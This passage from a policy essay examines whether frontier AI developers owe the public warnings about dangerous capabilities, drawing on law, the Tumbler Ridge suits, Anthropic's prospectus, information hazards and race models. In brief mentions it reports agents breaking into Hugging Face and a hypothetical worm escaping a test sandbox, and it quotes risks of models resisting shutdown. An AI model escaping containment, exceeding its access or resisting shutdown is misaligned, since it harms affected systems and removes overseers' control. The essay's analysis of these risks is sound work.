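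*OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports Altman's view, given in October 2026, that the world should put up with some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. The same month, according to Mint, he said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, that nobody should take such a risk, and that OpenAI had not. Both statements are sensible enough, but anyone who wants to know whether the actual risk is closer to a few more scams or to a 10% chance of extinction has to rely on people like Altman, and those people disagree. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. This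 is a personal estimate over a longer period than Altman's, so the two don't flatly contradict each other. Still, the people bearing the risk have an interest in knowing that a specialist at a leading company thinks it may be that high, and why.

Altman has also complained about the industry's warnings. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that he told a podcast in August that AI builders had talked for years about extinction and lost jobs without properly explaining the benefits or how to reduce the dangers. He then parodied their tone with "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". His complaint bears on what a warning should contain, but doesn't count against giving one. People deciding whether to accept a risk need to know what they would get for it, just as a patient needs to know what an operation is for.

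### Governing what one cannot see

1. Citizens and their representatives are entitled to decide how their society handles grave public risks.
2. They can't decide well about facts that a company hides from them.
3. Frontier developers have facts about such risks that nobody else can supply.
4. Therefore the developers must disclose these facts to citizens and their representatives.

Suppose that the dam is safe tonight, but the pressure on it has risen a little every year, and next month the town will vote on whether to strengthen the wall. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the engineer has no reason to wake anyone. But she would wrong the townspeople if she let them vote without showing them her records. The case supports the argument from self-government and applies to capability trends, which can matter a great deal to a legislature before any model has crossed a threshold.

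People who disagree about much else in AI policy support this argument. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes the governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who wrote that deliberate regulation "is simply impossible" if the public and even many specialists "have no idea what is being built". Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and wants slower progress partly to leave time for public debate. International Business Times reports that he told CNN the technology "belongs to all of us".

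A government might seem a better recipient of a warning than the public, because citizens have already delegated their security to it. It can keep a secret, employ experts and order a company to act, while most voters can't interpret the results of a cyber test. On this view, a developer that fully briefs the responsible agency has done its duty, and a public statement is optional.

A confidential warning to the government is enough for the details of an attack, but the public should know that a danger exists and how large it is, because voters who don't know that a company warned their government can't judge how the government responded. Officials may also have reasons to keep quiet. In May 2025 Axios described the American government as saying little about job losses from AI because it feared losing ground to China or alarming workers. Most of the people exposed to an American model also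 live in other countries, such as Thailand, so they have no representatives in Washington and wouldn't learn of the danger from a confidential briefing there.

Anthropic (2026) wants frontier developers to inform both the public and the government. Its framework for advanced AI would legally require them to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency that can act on the results.

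Self-government also requires that warnings come with evidence the public can judge for itself. In September 2026 Altman told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and asked people to "take our word for it" that far more capable ones were coming soon (Mint, *Future AI to have 'superhuman' capabilities*). He was probably right, and the remark is better than silence. But voters who take a company's word let the company decide what they should worry about. Karpf (2026) makes a related point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Amodei, who called for a slowdown while Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. The public needs more evidence when the speaker has more to gain from being believed.

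### Keeping one's word

1. Anyone who deliberately leads others to rely on them for a warning must give it, or tell those people in good time to stop relying on them.
2. Some frontier developers have led people to rely on them for warnings about dangerous capabilities.
3. Therefore those developers must give the warnings, or tell people in good time to stop relying on them.

Suppose that the passer-by meets the town's watchman at the dam and offers to watch the gauge until morning, and the watchman goes home. The passer-by now has a duty to stay. He can't leave at midnight just because he is cold, even if the pressure is normal when he goes. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explains such duties by the expectations that one person intentionally creates in another. He also defends a weaker principle for people who have led others to expect something without quite promising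 it. They must take reasonable steps to prevent the losses that would result if they don't follow through, and a timely warning that they have changed their minds can be enough. Under that principle, the passer-by may leave if he wakes the watchman first.

Company leaders' statements about their own obligations mostly fall short of promises. Amodei made his clearest statement in May 2025, when he told Axios that the producers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He was talking about jobs, and said workers would be a little better off if somebody managed to warn them. But his reason, that the people who build the technology can see what is coming and others can't, applies at least as well to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Other AI executives had expressed the same deep concern to Axios only in private, so if they believed it, they were keeping a similar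 warning from workers.

Amodei went further in a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, saying "I won't lie to you" and adding that "for too long the industry lied to people" by denying that the technology had risks. He accused the whole industry, possibly including his own company, without naming anyone. His accusation implies that developers owe the public at least honesty. But a duty not to lie is narrower than a duty to warn, because a company can fulfill it by saying nothing.

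Altman's language is vaguer. According to Mint, he said in the same month that no intellectually honest person could look at recent progress "and not feel the weight of responsibility in front of us". He connected that responsibility with being cautious and delaying releases until safeguards catch up, which a company could do without telling the public why.

In his remark about a duty, Amodei acknowledges an obligation that he thinks already exists, but he doesn't promise to fulfil it. The remark still makes it awkward for Anthropic to deny the duty later. Although he spoke for all the producers of the technology, he can't bind Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The companies' published policies contain more specific commitments, but the usual objection is that these policies only state present plans, which a company may revise.

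Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy among the company's disappointments because it dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Calvin's list and the measures Amodei cited in reply, such as the delay of Mythos and Anthropic's extensive public reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and advises readers to plan accordingly.

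The advice is sound, and it shows how far the objection succeeds. A company may withdraw a promise if it does so openly and early enough for people to make other arrangements, but it may not let the promise lapse quietly while regulators and customers still rely on it. Thezvi thinks something like this has begun to happen with Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He credits the companies for letting the evaluators in, but says that concerns about intellectual property have kept their access short of what the companies promised. Anyone who relies on those evaluators for early warning of a danger needs to know what the evaluators can't see.

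A more serious weakness of the argument from a company's promises is that it binds only companies that have made promises, and those that promise more owe more. If promises were the only ground for a duty to warn, a developer could escape the duty by making none. This is a good reason to treat promises as an addition to the other grounds.

### The public, or only someone

Several objections narrow what the arguments require, but none defeats an argument outright. Risk creation is the strongest basis for a duty to warn somebody. It holds even when warning is expensive, when other companies are building similar models and when a criminal would do the harm. Superior knowledge makes warning more urgent while a developer is the only one who knows. Under both arguments, the warning should go to people who can use it, such as the maintainers of a flawed database or the hospitals that run it, and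 the public has no special standing. Transformer similarly says that news that a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon should reach biosecurity experts and officials immediately.

A developer often can't find all these people. It can telephone the maintainers of one database, but it has no list of every hospital, water company and volunteer programmer whom a new capability endangers. Similarly, the engineer couldn't find every camper scattered along the river, so she would have to sound a siren. A duty to warn many unknown people can therefore become a duty to warn the public, even though most members of the public can do little about the danger.

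Consent and self-government support a public warning more directly, because everyone exposed to a serious risk has a claim to know of it and every voter has a share in deciding what to do. They also require less detail, since a voter can decide whether AI companies need tighter rules without knowing the steps of an attack. She needs to know what kind of harm has become possible, how serious and likely it is, how fast the capability is growing, and what evidence the company has. If even this would help an attacker, the duty may have to give way for a time, but general statements rarely help attackers much.

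These arguments support a mixed judgment of how OpenAI handled Astra. Its first statement was prompt, but because it created the risk, it also owed defenders advice, and it owed voters enough evidence to judge its claim. Transformer reports that Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks developers should tell the public about a capability closer to when they notice it, so that people have longer to prepare. By that standard, OpenAI's evidence came late, unless the company had only just obtained it.

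The case of Anthropic's unreleased models is less dramatic but perhaps more important. The company's research had sped up, which didn't call for an emergency response. A defender of Anthropic could add that a pace of research isn't yet a danger to anyone, and the arguments from risk creation and rescue barely apply to it. But legislators were already debating how to govern AI, and METR later judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. If METR was right, the report misinformed the public about something relevant to that debate.

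## What general law already requires

A developer can have a moral duty to warn people long before anyone is harmed. Most American law that binds every company applies only after someone has been injured, bought a product or relied on a statement. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model, and the model takes over a realistic copy of a hospital's network without human help. Most of this law may not apply yet, because nobody outside the company has used the model and it has hurt no one.

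An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability can probably keep the finding to itself. In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad American requirement to disclose alarming capabilities that haven't yet led to concrete harm. Some states have started to pass laws aimed at frontier developers, but where those don't apply, a developer has the same general legal duties as any other business.

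### Strangers and makers

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. State judges have made most of it, and they generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, even when the rescue would be easy. In most states, a passer-by who saw from a dam's gauge that people were in danger but didn't warn them would therefore not be liable to the families of those who drowned.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty doesn't depend on a contract or a sale, so it covers unreleased models. In one of the paper's examples, a company's researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company may be liable even though it never released the model.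 OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face.

The developer in the June case therefore already has a duty of care, but nobody can enforce it yet because nobody has been injured. To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the failure injured her. If criminals use the model against a hospital in October, a jury can then ask whether a reasonable company would have warned hospitals in June.

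The prospect of a lawsuit might still persuade the company to speak. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to omit a precaution whose burden, B, is less than PL, the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose that a warning would cost the developer $10 million in lost business and would remove a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss. PL is then $50 million, so silence is careless. But a company that cares only about its own money will compare B with qPL, where q is the chance that victims trace the harm to the company and win. If q is 10%, the company expects to pay $5 million for staying silent, which is less than the $10 million cost of a warning.

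There are good reasons to expect q to be low. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, and that a final judgment can take years or even decades. A company also can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, where a warning could do the most good.

A developer might also argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept this defence if the defendant couldn't have foreseen the crime, but the June test would make it hard for a developer to claim that. Even when the misuse was foreseeable, some courts have protected manufacturers, notably gun makers, because the judges thought liability would be bad policy. Developers could therefore face different rules in different states.

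### Warnings that come with a product

Product liability law includes an explicit duty to warn. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of state law, treats a product as defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without those warnings. This is why medicines come with leaflets about side effects.

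The duty falls on companies that sell or distribute a product, and the developer in the June case has done neither. It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product, and it usually seemed not to unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead.

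Even if courts settle that point in favour of plaintiffs, the warning would often go to the wrong people. A medicine leaflet helps because the patients who receive it are the people at risk. When someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the attacker is a user, but the hospital may never have used the model. A label stating that the model can break into hospital systems would probably interest attackers more than the people they might harm.

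A manufacturer sometimes learns of a danger only after the sale. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Supreme Court of Michigan held that General Motors should have warned owners when it discovered that the brakes on some of its Buicks could fail. Many states now recognise a duty of this kind. Under the *Restatement*, a seller has to give a warning after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would, which is the case when:

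1. the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. it can identify the people to warn and can assume that they don't know of the risk;
3. it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning;
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The duty doesn't apply to an unreleased model, because it hasn't been sold. It fits better if the developer, while studying the June result, finds that a model already on the market can do the same thing with better tools. If that model counts as a product, the company has sold something it now knows to be dangerous. It can contact its customers, but it can't identify every hospital they could attack. The law of product warnings is therefore more useful for dangers discovered after a model's release than for those discovered before it, when the public knows least about the model.

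### A dangerous user and a dangerous capability

American courts make an exception to the rule about strangers when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or with the person who poses the danger. The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A California statute later narrowed this duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

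Lawsuits against OpenAI may show whether a duty like this applies to an AI company. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. OpenAI closed the account, and Van Rootselaar opened another.

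OpenAI disputes parts of this account but accepts that it did not alert the police before the shooting, and Altman has apologised to the town. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware) reports the company's explanation that the case did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat.

By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits from survivors, victims' families, the province and the school district. On the 18th it asked a federal court in California to dismiss them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product. It also said that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On *Tarasoff*, it argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (also reported in Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In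 Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a Florida case.

The court had not ruled on the duty by early December. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons. On 17 December she was due to hear OpenAI's request to have the cases tried in British Columbia instead. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports the company's view that Canadian courts are best placed to apply the province's law. If the judge grants the request, the cases may decide little about American law.

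A victory for the plaintiffs would help establish what a company owes when it knows of a dangerous user, which is different from knowing of a dangerous capability. According to British Columbia's complaint, OpenAI had the user's name, an email address and a general location. It could have given these to the police, who could have visited her. After the June test, by contrast, the developer has no suspect to report, and the possible victims include every hospital with a computer network.

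Courts have been reluctant to extend the duty to so many people. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, and he killed a boy within a day. The Supreme Court of California held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, partly because the court doubted that a general warning would have made anyone much safer. A developer could make the same argument against warning every hospital that attacks are about to get worse, although hospitals can do more with a warning than parents could have.

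In another respect, the case for a duty is stronger when the danger is a capability. The danger in the Tumbler Ridge cases was a person, Van Rootselaar, although the province alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her violent thoughts. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police therefore depends largely on an exception to the rule about strangers. The developer in the June case built the dangerous model, so it owes people reasonable care even without a special relationship. Even if OpenAI wins the Tumbler Ridge cases, a developer that handles a dangerous model carelessly could still be liable.

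### Silence and half-truths to investors

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. Its main rule against fraud applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it often allows them to stay silent. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company Basic had publicly and falsely denied that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Supreme Court said that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, so Basic could have answered "no comment" and was sued over its denials.

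The Court applied this distinction again in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel, and a coming international rule would sharply restrict that fuel's use in ships. Macquarie did not discuss the rule with investors, and its share price fell steeply when the storage business weakened. The Court held unanimously that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule for a pure omission but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. It compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert.

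The developer in the June case therefore does not have to tell investors how good its model is at hacking. But it takes a legal risk if it tells them that testing has gone well and the model is on course for release in September, even though the June result makes a delay likely.

The omitted fact also has to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under *Basic*, courts assess uncertain events by weighing their probability against their magnitude for the company. A 10% chance that the June result will cost the developer $20 billion in sales would be material to most investors. But a result could reveal a serious danger to hospitals and have little effect on profits. Some investors might welcome it, because a model that can break into networks can also help paying customers defend theirs.

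### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that offers shares to the public has less freedom to stay silent. Its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, must discuss the material factors that make the investment risky. If the company leaves out a material fact that the rules require, investors can sue without proving that it meant to deceive them.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, contains the most extensive risk disclosure from a frontier developer. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counts 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors, compared with 38 pages on risk factors for SpaceX. Lower counts come from a September draft, in which Reuters found about 80 pages of risks in a main body of 261.

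In the public filing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI's contribution to AI research could push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights the risk that models could "resist shutdown" or pass on flaws to their successors. The disclosure closest to the June case, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, is that Anthropic can't guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

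David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models mostly as a routine problem. The page count doesn't settle the disagreement, since many of the pages cover matters such as chip supplies and cloud contracts. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, also noted that companies going public commonly list many risks.

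The risk section is a weak public warning whichever reading is right. In the passages the press has quoted, Anthropic identifies dangers without saying which model might cause them or when. It also presents them largely as threats to its own business, and mentions safety incidents alongside "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The law encourages this, because a prospectus exists to tell investors what could happen to their money. A hospital manager who read all 93 pages would learn that Anthropic was worried about cyberattacks, but probably not how to prepare for one.

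In cases against Alphabet (2021) and Facebook (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors if its risk factors describe a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. If the developer in the June case sold shares in July and wrote only that its models "could" one day learn to attack networks, investors might have a claim. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic cited at least one real example, its discovery in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 targets. But a company can avoid the problem by saying generally that some of its models already have worrying abilities, and the public would learn little from that.

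Anthropic's share registration took effect on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). As a listed company, it now has to file regular reports, in which management must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. A rapid rise in model capabilities could qualify if, for example, it threatened to delay releases. After *Macquarie*, investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for leaving such a trend out entirely, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still take action.

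The SEC also requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Merken and Scarcella explain that the report has to cover the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company. The rule covers unauthorised events that put the company's own systems or information at risk, so it doesn't apply when a model takes over a practice network with its developer's permission. A developer also wouldn't normally have to report an attack by its model on somebody else's network, though the victim might have to if it is a listed company.

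### Safety claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella report that such practices could include concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. If the developer in the June case told customers that none of its models could break into a network, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, provided it was likely to affect their decisions. A company that promised in its safety framework to publish such results and then withheld them might face the same charge. The FTC has long pursued companies that broke their own privacy policies, but in this case it would have to show that customers cared about the promise.

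The FTC has a harder time acting against a company that says nothing. In a 1984 case, International Harvester had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors when the driver opened the fuel cap. The fuel had burned several people, one of them fatally. The FTC decided that the company's silence was not deceptive, because the company had not told a half-truth. But it found the silence unfair, because farmers had suffered serious injuries that they could not reasonably have avoided.

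This reasoning could apply when a developer sells a model without disclosing its dangers. But customers can't suffer an injury from a model that nobody has sold them, and the people most at risk from its hacking skills may not be customers. The FTC can bring an unfairness case over an injury that is likely but hasn't happened yet, though in the June case it would first have to find out about the test.

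### European product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a point that American courts are still arguing about. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. To help injured people prove their claims, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply.

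A European plaintiff might therefore obtain the June test results and use them against the developer, but only after suffering damage. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it shows that it didn't put the product on the market or into service. The Directive makes it riskier to release a dangerous model without a proper warning, but it doesn't require a developer to warn anyone about a model it hasn't released.

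### The gap

Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour seen in testing if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. The June case falls into this gap. All 50 states require companies to notify people of certain breaches of personal data, but the practice network contained no real patients' records. The developer may have no public shareholders, and it has no customers for the model.

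The gap is widest early in the adaptation window, when defenders have the most time to prepare. If the developer releases the model in September and criminals use it to attack a hospital in October, several duties may apply within days of the attack, too late to warn the hospital. The hospital may have to notify its patients, and the developer, if publicly listed, may have to tell investors about the lawsuits it expects.

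## When a warning can itself cause harm

The law mostly leaves a developer free to keep quiet about an unreleased model, and sometimes that is the responsible choice. A warning can be true and well supported and still make things worse. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gave that name to risks that come from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

A warning about a dangerous AI capability can do harm in three main ways. Attackers may learn what has become possible, rival developers may cut corners to catch up, and people may stop listening after several false alarms. A developer has to weigh these harms against the time an early warning gives defenders.

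### What attackers learn

Attackers gain most from details. Bostrom calls specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras used records from 11 million computers to study 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone made them public. Once the flaws were public, attacks on them increased, in the worst case by a factor of about 100,000. This is strong evidence against publishing the details of a flaw that nobody has repaired.

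A general warning that leaves out such details can still help an attacker. An idea hazard arises when the idea alone is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. For example, when other countries learn that a nuclear bomb works, they know that building one is worth the effort. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger that was already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and public discussion of the worst ones saves an attacker some of the work of finding them.

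In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul and described it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). The memo shows that public worry can give terrorists an idea, but it is a single case, and as far as anyone knows, al-Qaeda never made a working biological weapon. It lacked the skill, which a capable AI model might supply.

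The harm a warning can cause therefore depends partly on whether attackers can already use the model. If a company announces that a publicly available model can break into hospital networks, attackers can try it immediately. If the model is unreleased, they can only wait, experiment with the models they have, or try to steal the new one. Theft is a real concern because announcing an exceptional hacking model gives spies a reason to break into the company.

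Secrecy does similar harm when it fails. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom's paper catalogues harms that information can cause. He says he doesn't try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. A developer therefore can't justify silence just by calling something an information hazard. It also has to explain what an attacker would learn that they couldn't easily learn elsewhere.

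### What rivals learn

A warning also tells other developers how far ahead the leader is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied the effect of such knowledge with a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

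x − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

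The number μ shows how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 1.5, the largest possible gap in ability is one and a half times what a team gains by dropping every precaution. For two teams and that value of μ, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
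| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Risk increases most when teams learn their own capability. A warning can't prevent that, since developers test their own models anyway. It can move the teams from the third column to the fourth, but here that makes little difference. It raises the risk slightly when enmity is complete and lowers it slightly when enmity is milder. The effect is larger if ability counts for more. With μ at 4 and complete enmity, the risk rises from about 8% to about 23%.

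A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Once teams know each other's capability, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind.

In this model the higher score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the side that is behind a chance. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

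1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and over 99% if m is 50.

In a model of states racing to develop a technology, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when luck has little effect on who wins. Their parameter m rises as luck matters less, and in their main example public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at m = 6. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, while states that discover they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so the first effect is stronger.

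It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and everyone knows how to turn resources into progress. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, since scaling laws let developers predict some of what more computing power will bring. But the lead has passed from one developer to another in 2026 without ending the race, which suggests that small leads have not mattered that much so far.

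Their historical cases are suggestive. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without offering proof. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while the United States had 40. By contrast, the Sputnik satellite launch in 1957 was proof that anyone could see, and it showed that the race was close. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret, and no rival hurried to match them.

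Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. America might have built many missiles whatever Khrushchev said. Still, the missile case should worry a developer that plans to announce a frightening capability without giving evidence. Its rivals would learn that they were behind, but could easily overestimate the gap.

Neither model can settle whether a company should warn the public, because both leave out how people outside the race might respond, for example by repairing software or through government intervention. A rival will also learn most of what a warning contains when the AI system is released, so a warning mainly lets it react some months earlier. Charnock and colleagues raise a more specific worry, that competitors might speed up their own AI research if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use. They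 suggest giving such figures to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. The danger is plausible, but they don't report a case in which it happened. The evidence that warnings fuel a race is mostly theoretical, and the theoretical results are mixed.

### Alarms that come to nothing

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Although OpenAI had been open about its uncertainty, an episode like this makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

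The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical difference between areas.

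A developer can warn the public before it is certain of a danger. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers repeatedly decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often the volunteers followed advice, but telling them the probability of frost led them to follow it more often and make better decisions. This counts against phrases such as OpenAI's "cannot rule out", which give no probability.

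People know by morning whether a forecast tornado came, but a warning about AI can look false because it led people to prevent the harm. If hospitals repair their systems and no attack follows, somebody will say the danger was never real. People still argue this way about the millennium bug, which caused little trouble after programmers around the world worked to fix it before 2000. False alarms about AI are therefore hard to count, although there is fairly good evidence that false alarms make people less careful.

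### What early notice is worth

A warning also gives defenders time to prepare, which has to be weighed against these harms. The adaptation window ends when a capability becomes widely available, and a reasonable date for that is the release of an open model with the same capability. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer can't shut attackers out, and users can remove its safeguards.

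Suppose that a developer finds a capability b months before it releases the model, and that an open model catches up g months after the release. If the developer waits d months after its discovery before warning anyone, defenders have

T = b + g − d

months to prepare. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If a developer finds the capability two months before release, a warning on the day of discovery gives defenders six months, and a warning on the day of release gives them four. In July AISI estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months for two leading open models. On those figures, the early warning gives six to nine months instead of four to seven.

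The extra two months matter most to organisations that would be slightly too late without them. A hospital that needs five months to replace a vulnerable system will be ready in time if it is warned at discovery, but a month late if it is warned at release. One that needs a year will be late either way, though it could use the time to disconnect the system.

The example assumes that the average lag holds for this capability, although open models may catch up faster in some fields than in others. It also assumes that attackers can't steal the closed model or get past its safeguards after release, and that defenders believe the warning and start work at once.

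Finally, the example assumes that the warning doesn't make the open model arrive sooner. If rivals respond by working faster and an equivalent open model arrives r months earlier, defenders have only b + g − d − r months. The early warning still gains them time if r is less than two. A developer that stays silent for fear of a race is therefore assuming that its warning would speed rivals up by more than the notice it gives. That is less likely if the warning leaves out how the company built the model.

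### Telling some people first

A developer can get much of the benefit of early notice, with less of the harm, by telling different people different things at different times. Security researchers have done this for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder of a flaw first tells the software's maintainers privately, so that they can write a patch and users can install it before the flaw becomes public. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, the finder usually publishes the flaw 90 days after discovery or, if the patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

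The delay after a patch protects people who are slow to update, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. The 90-day limit protects users from maintainers who might otherwise do nothing.

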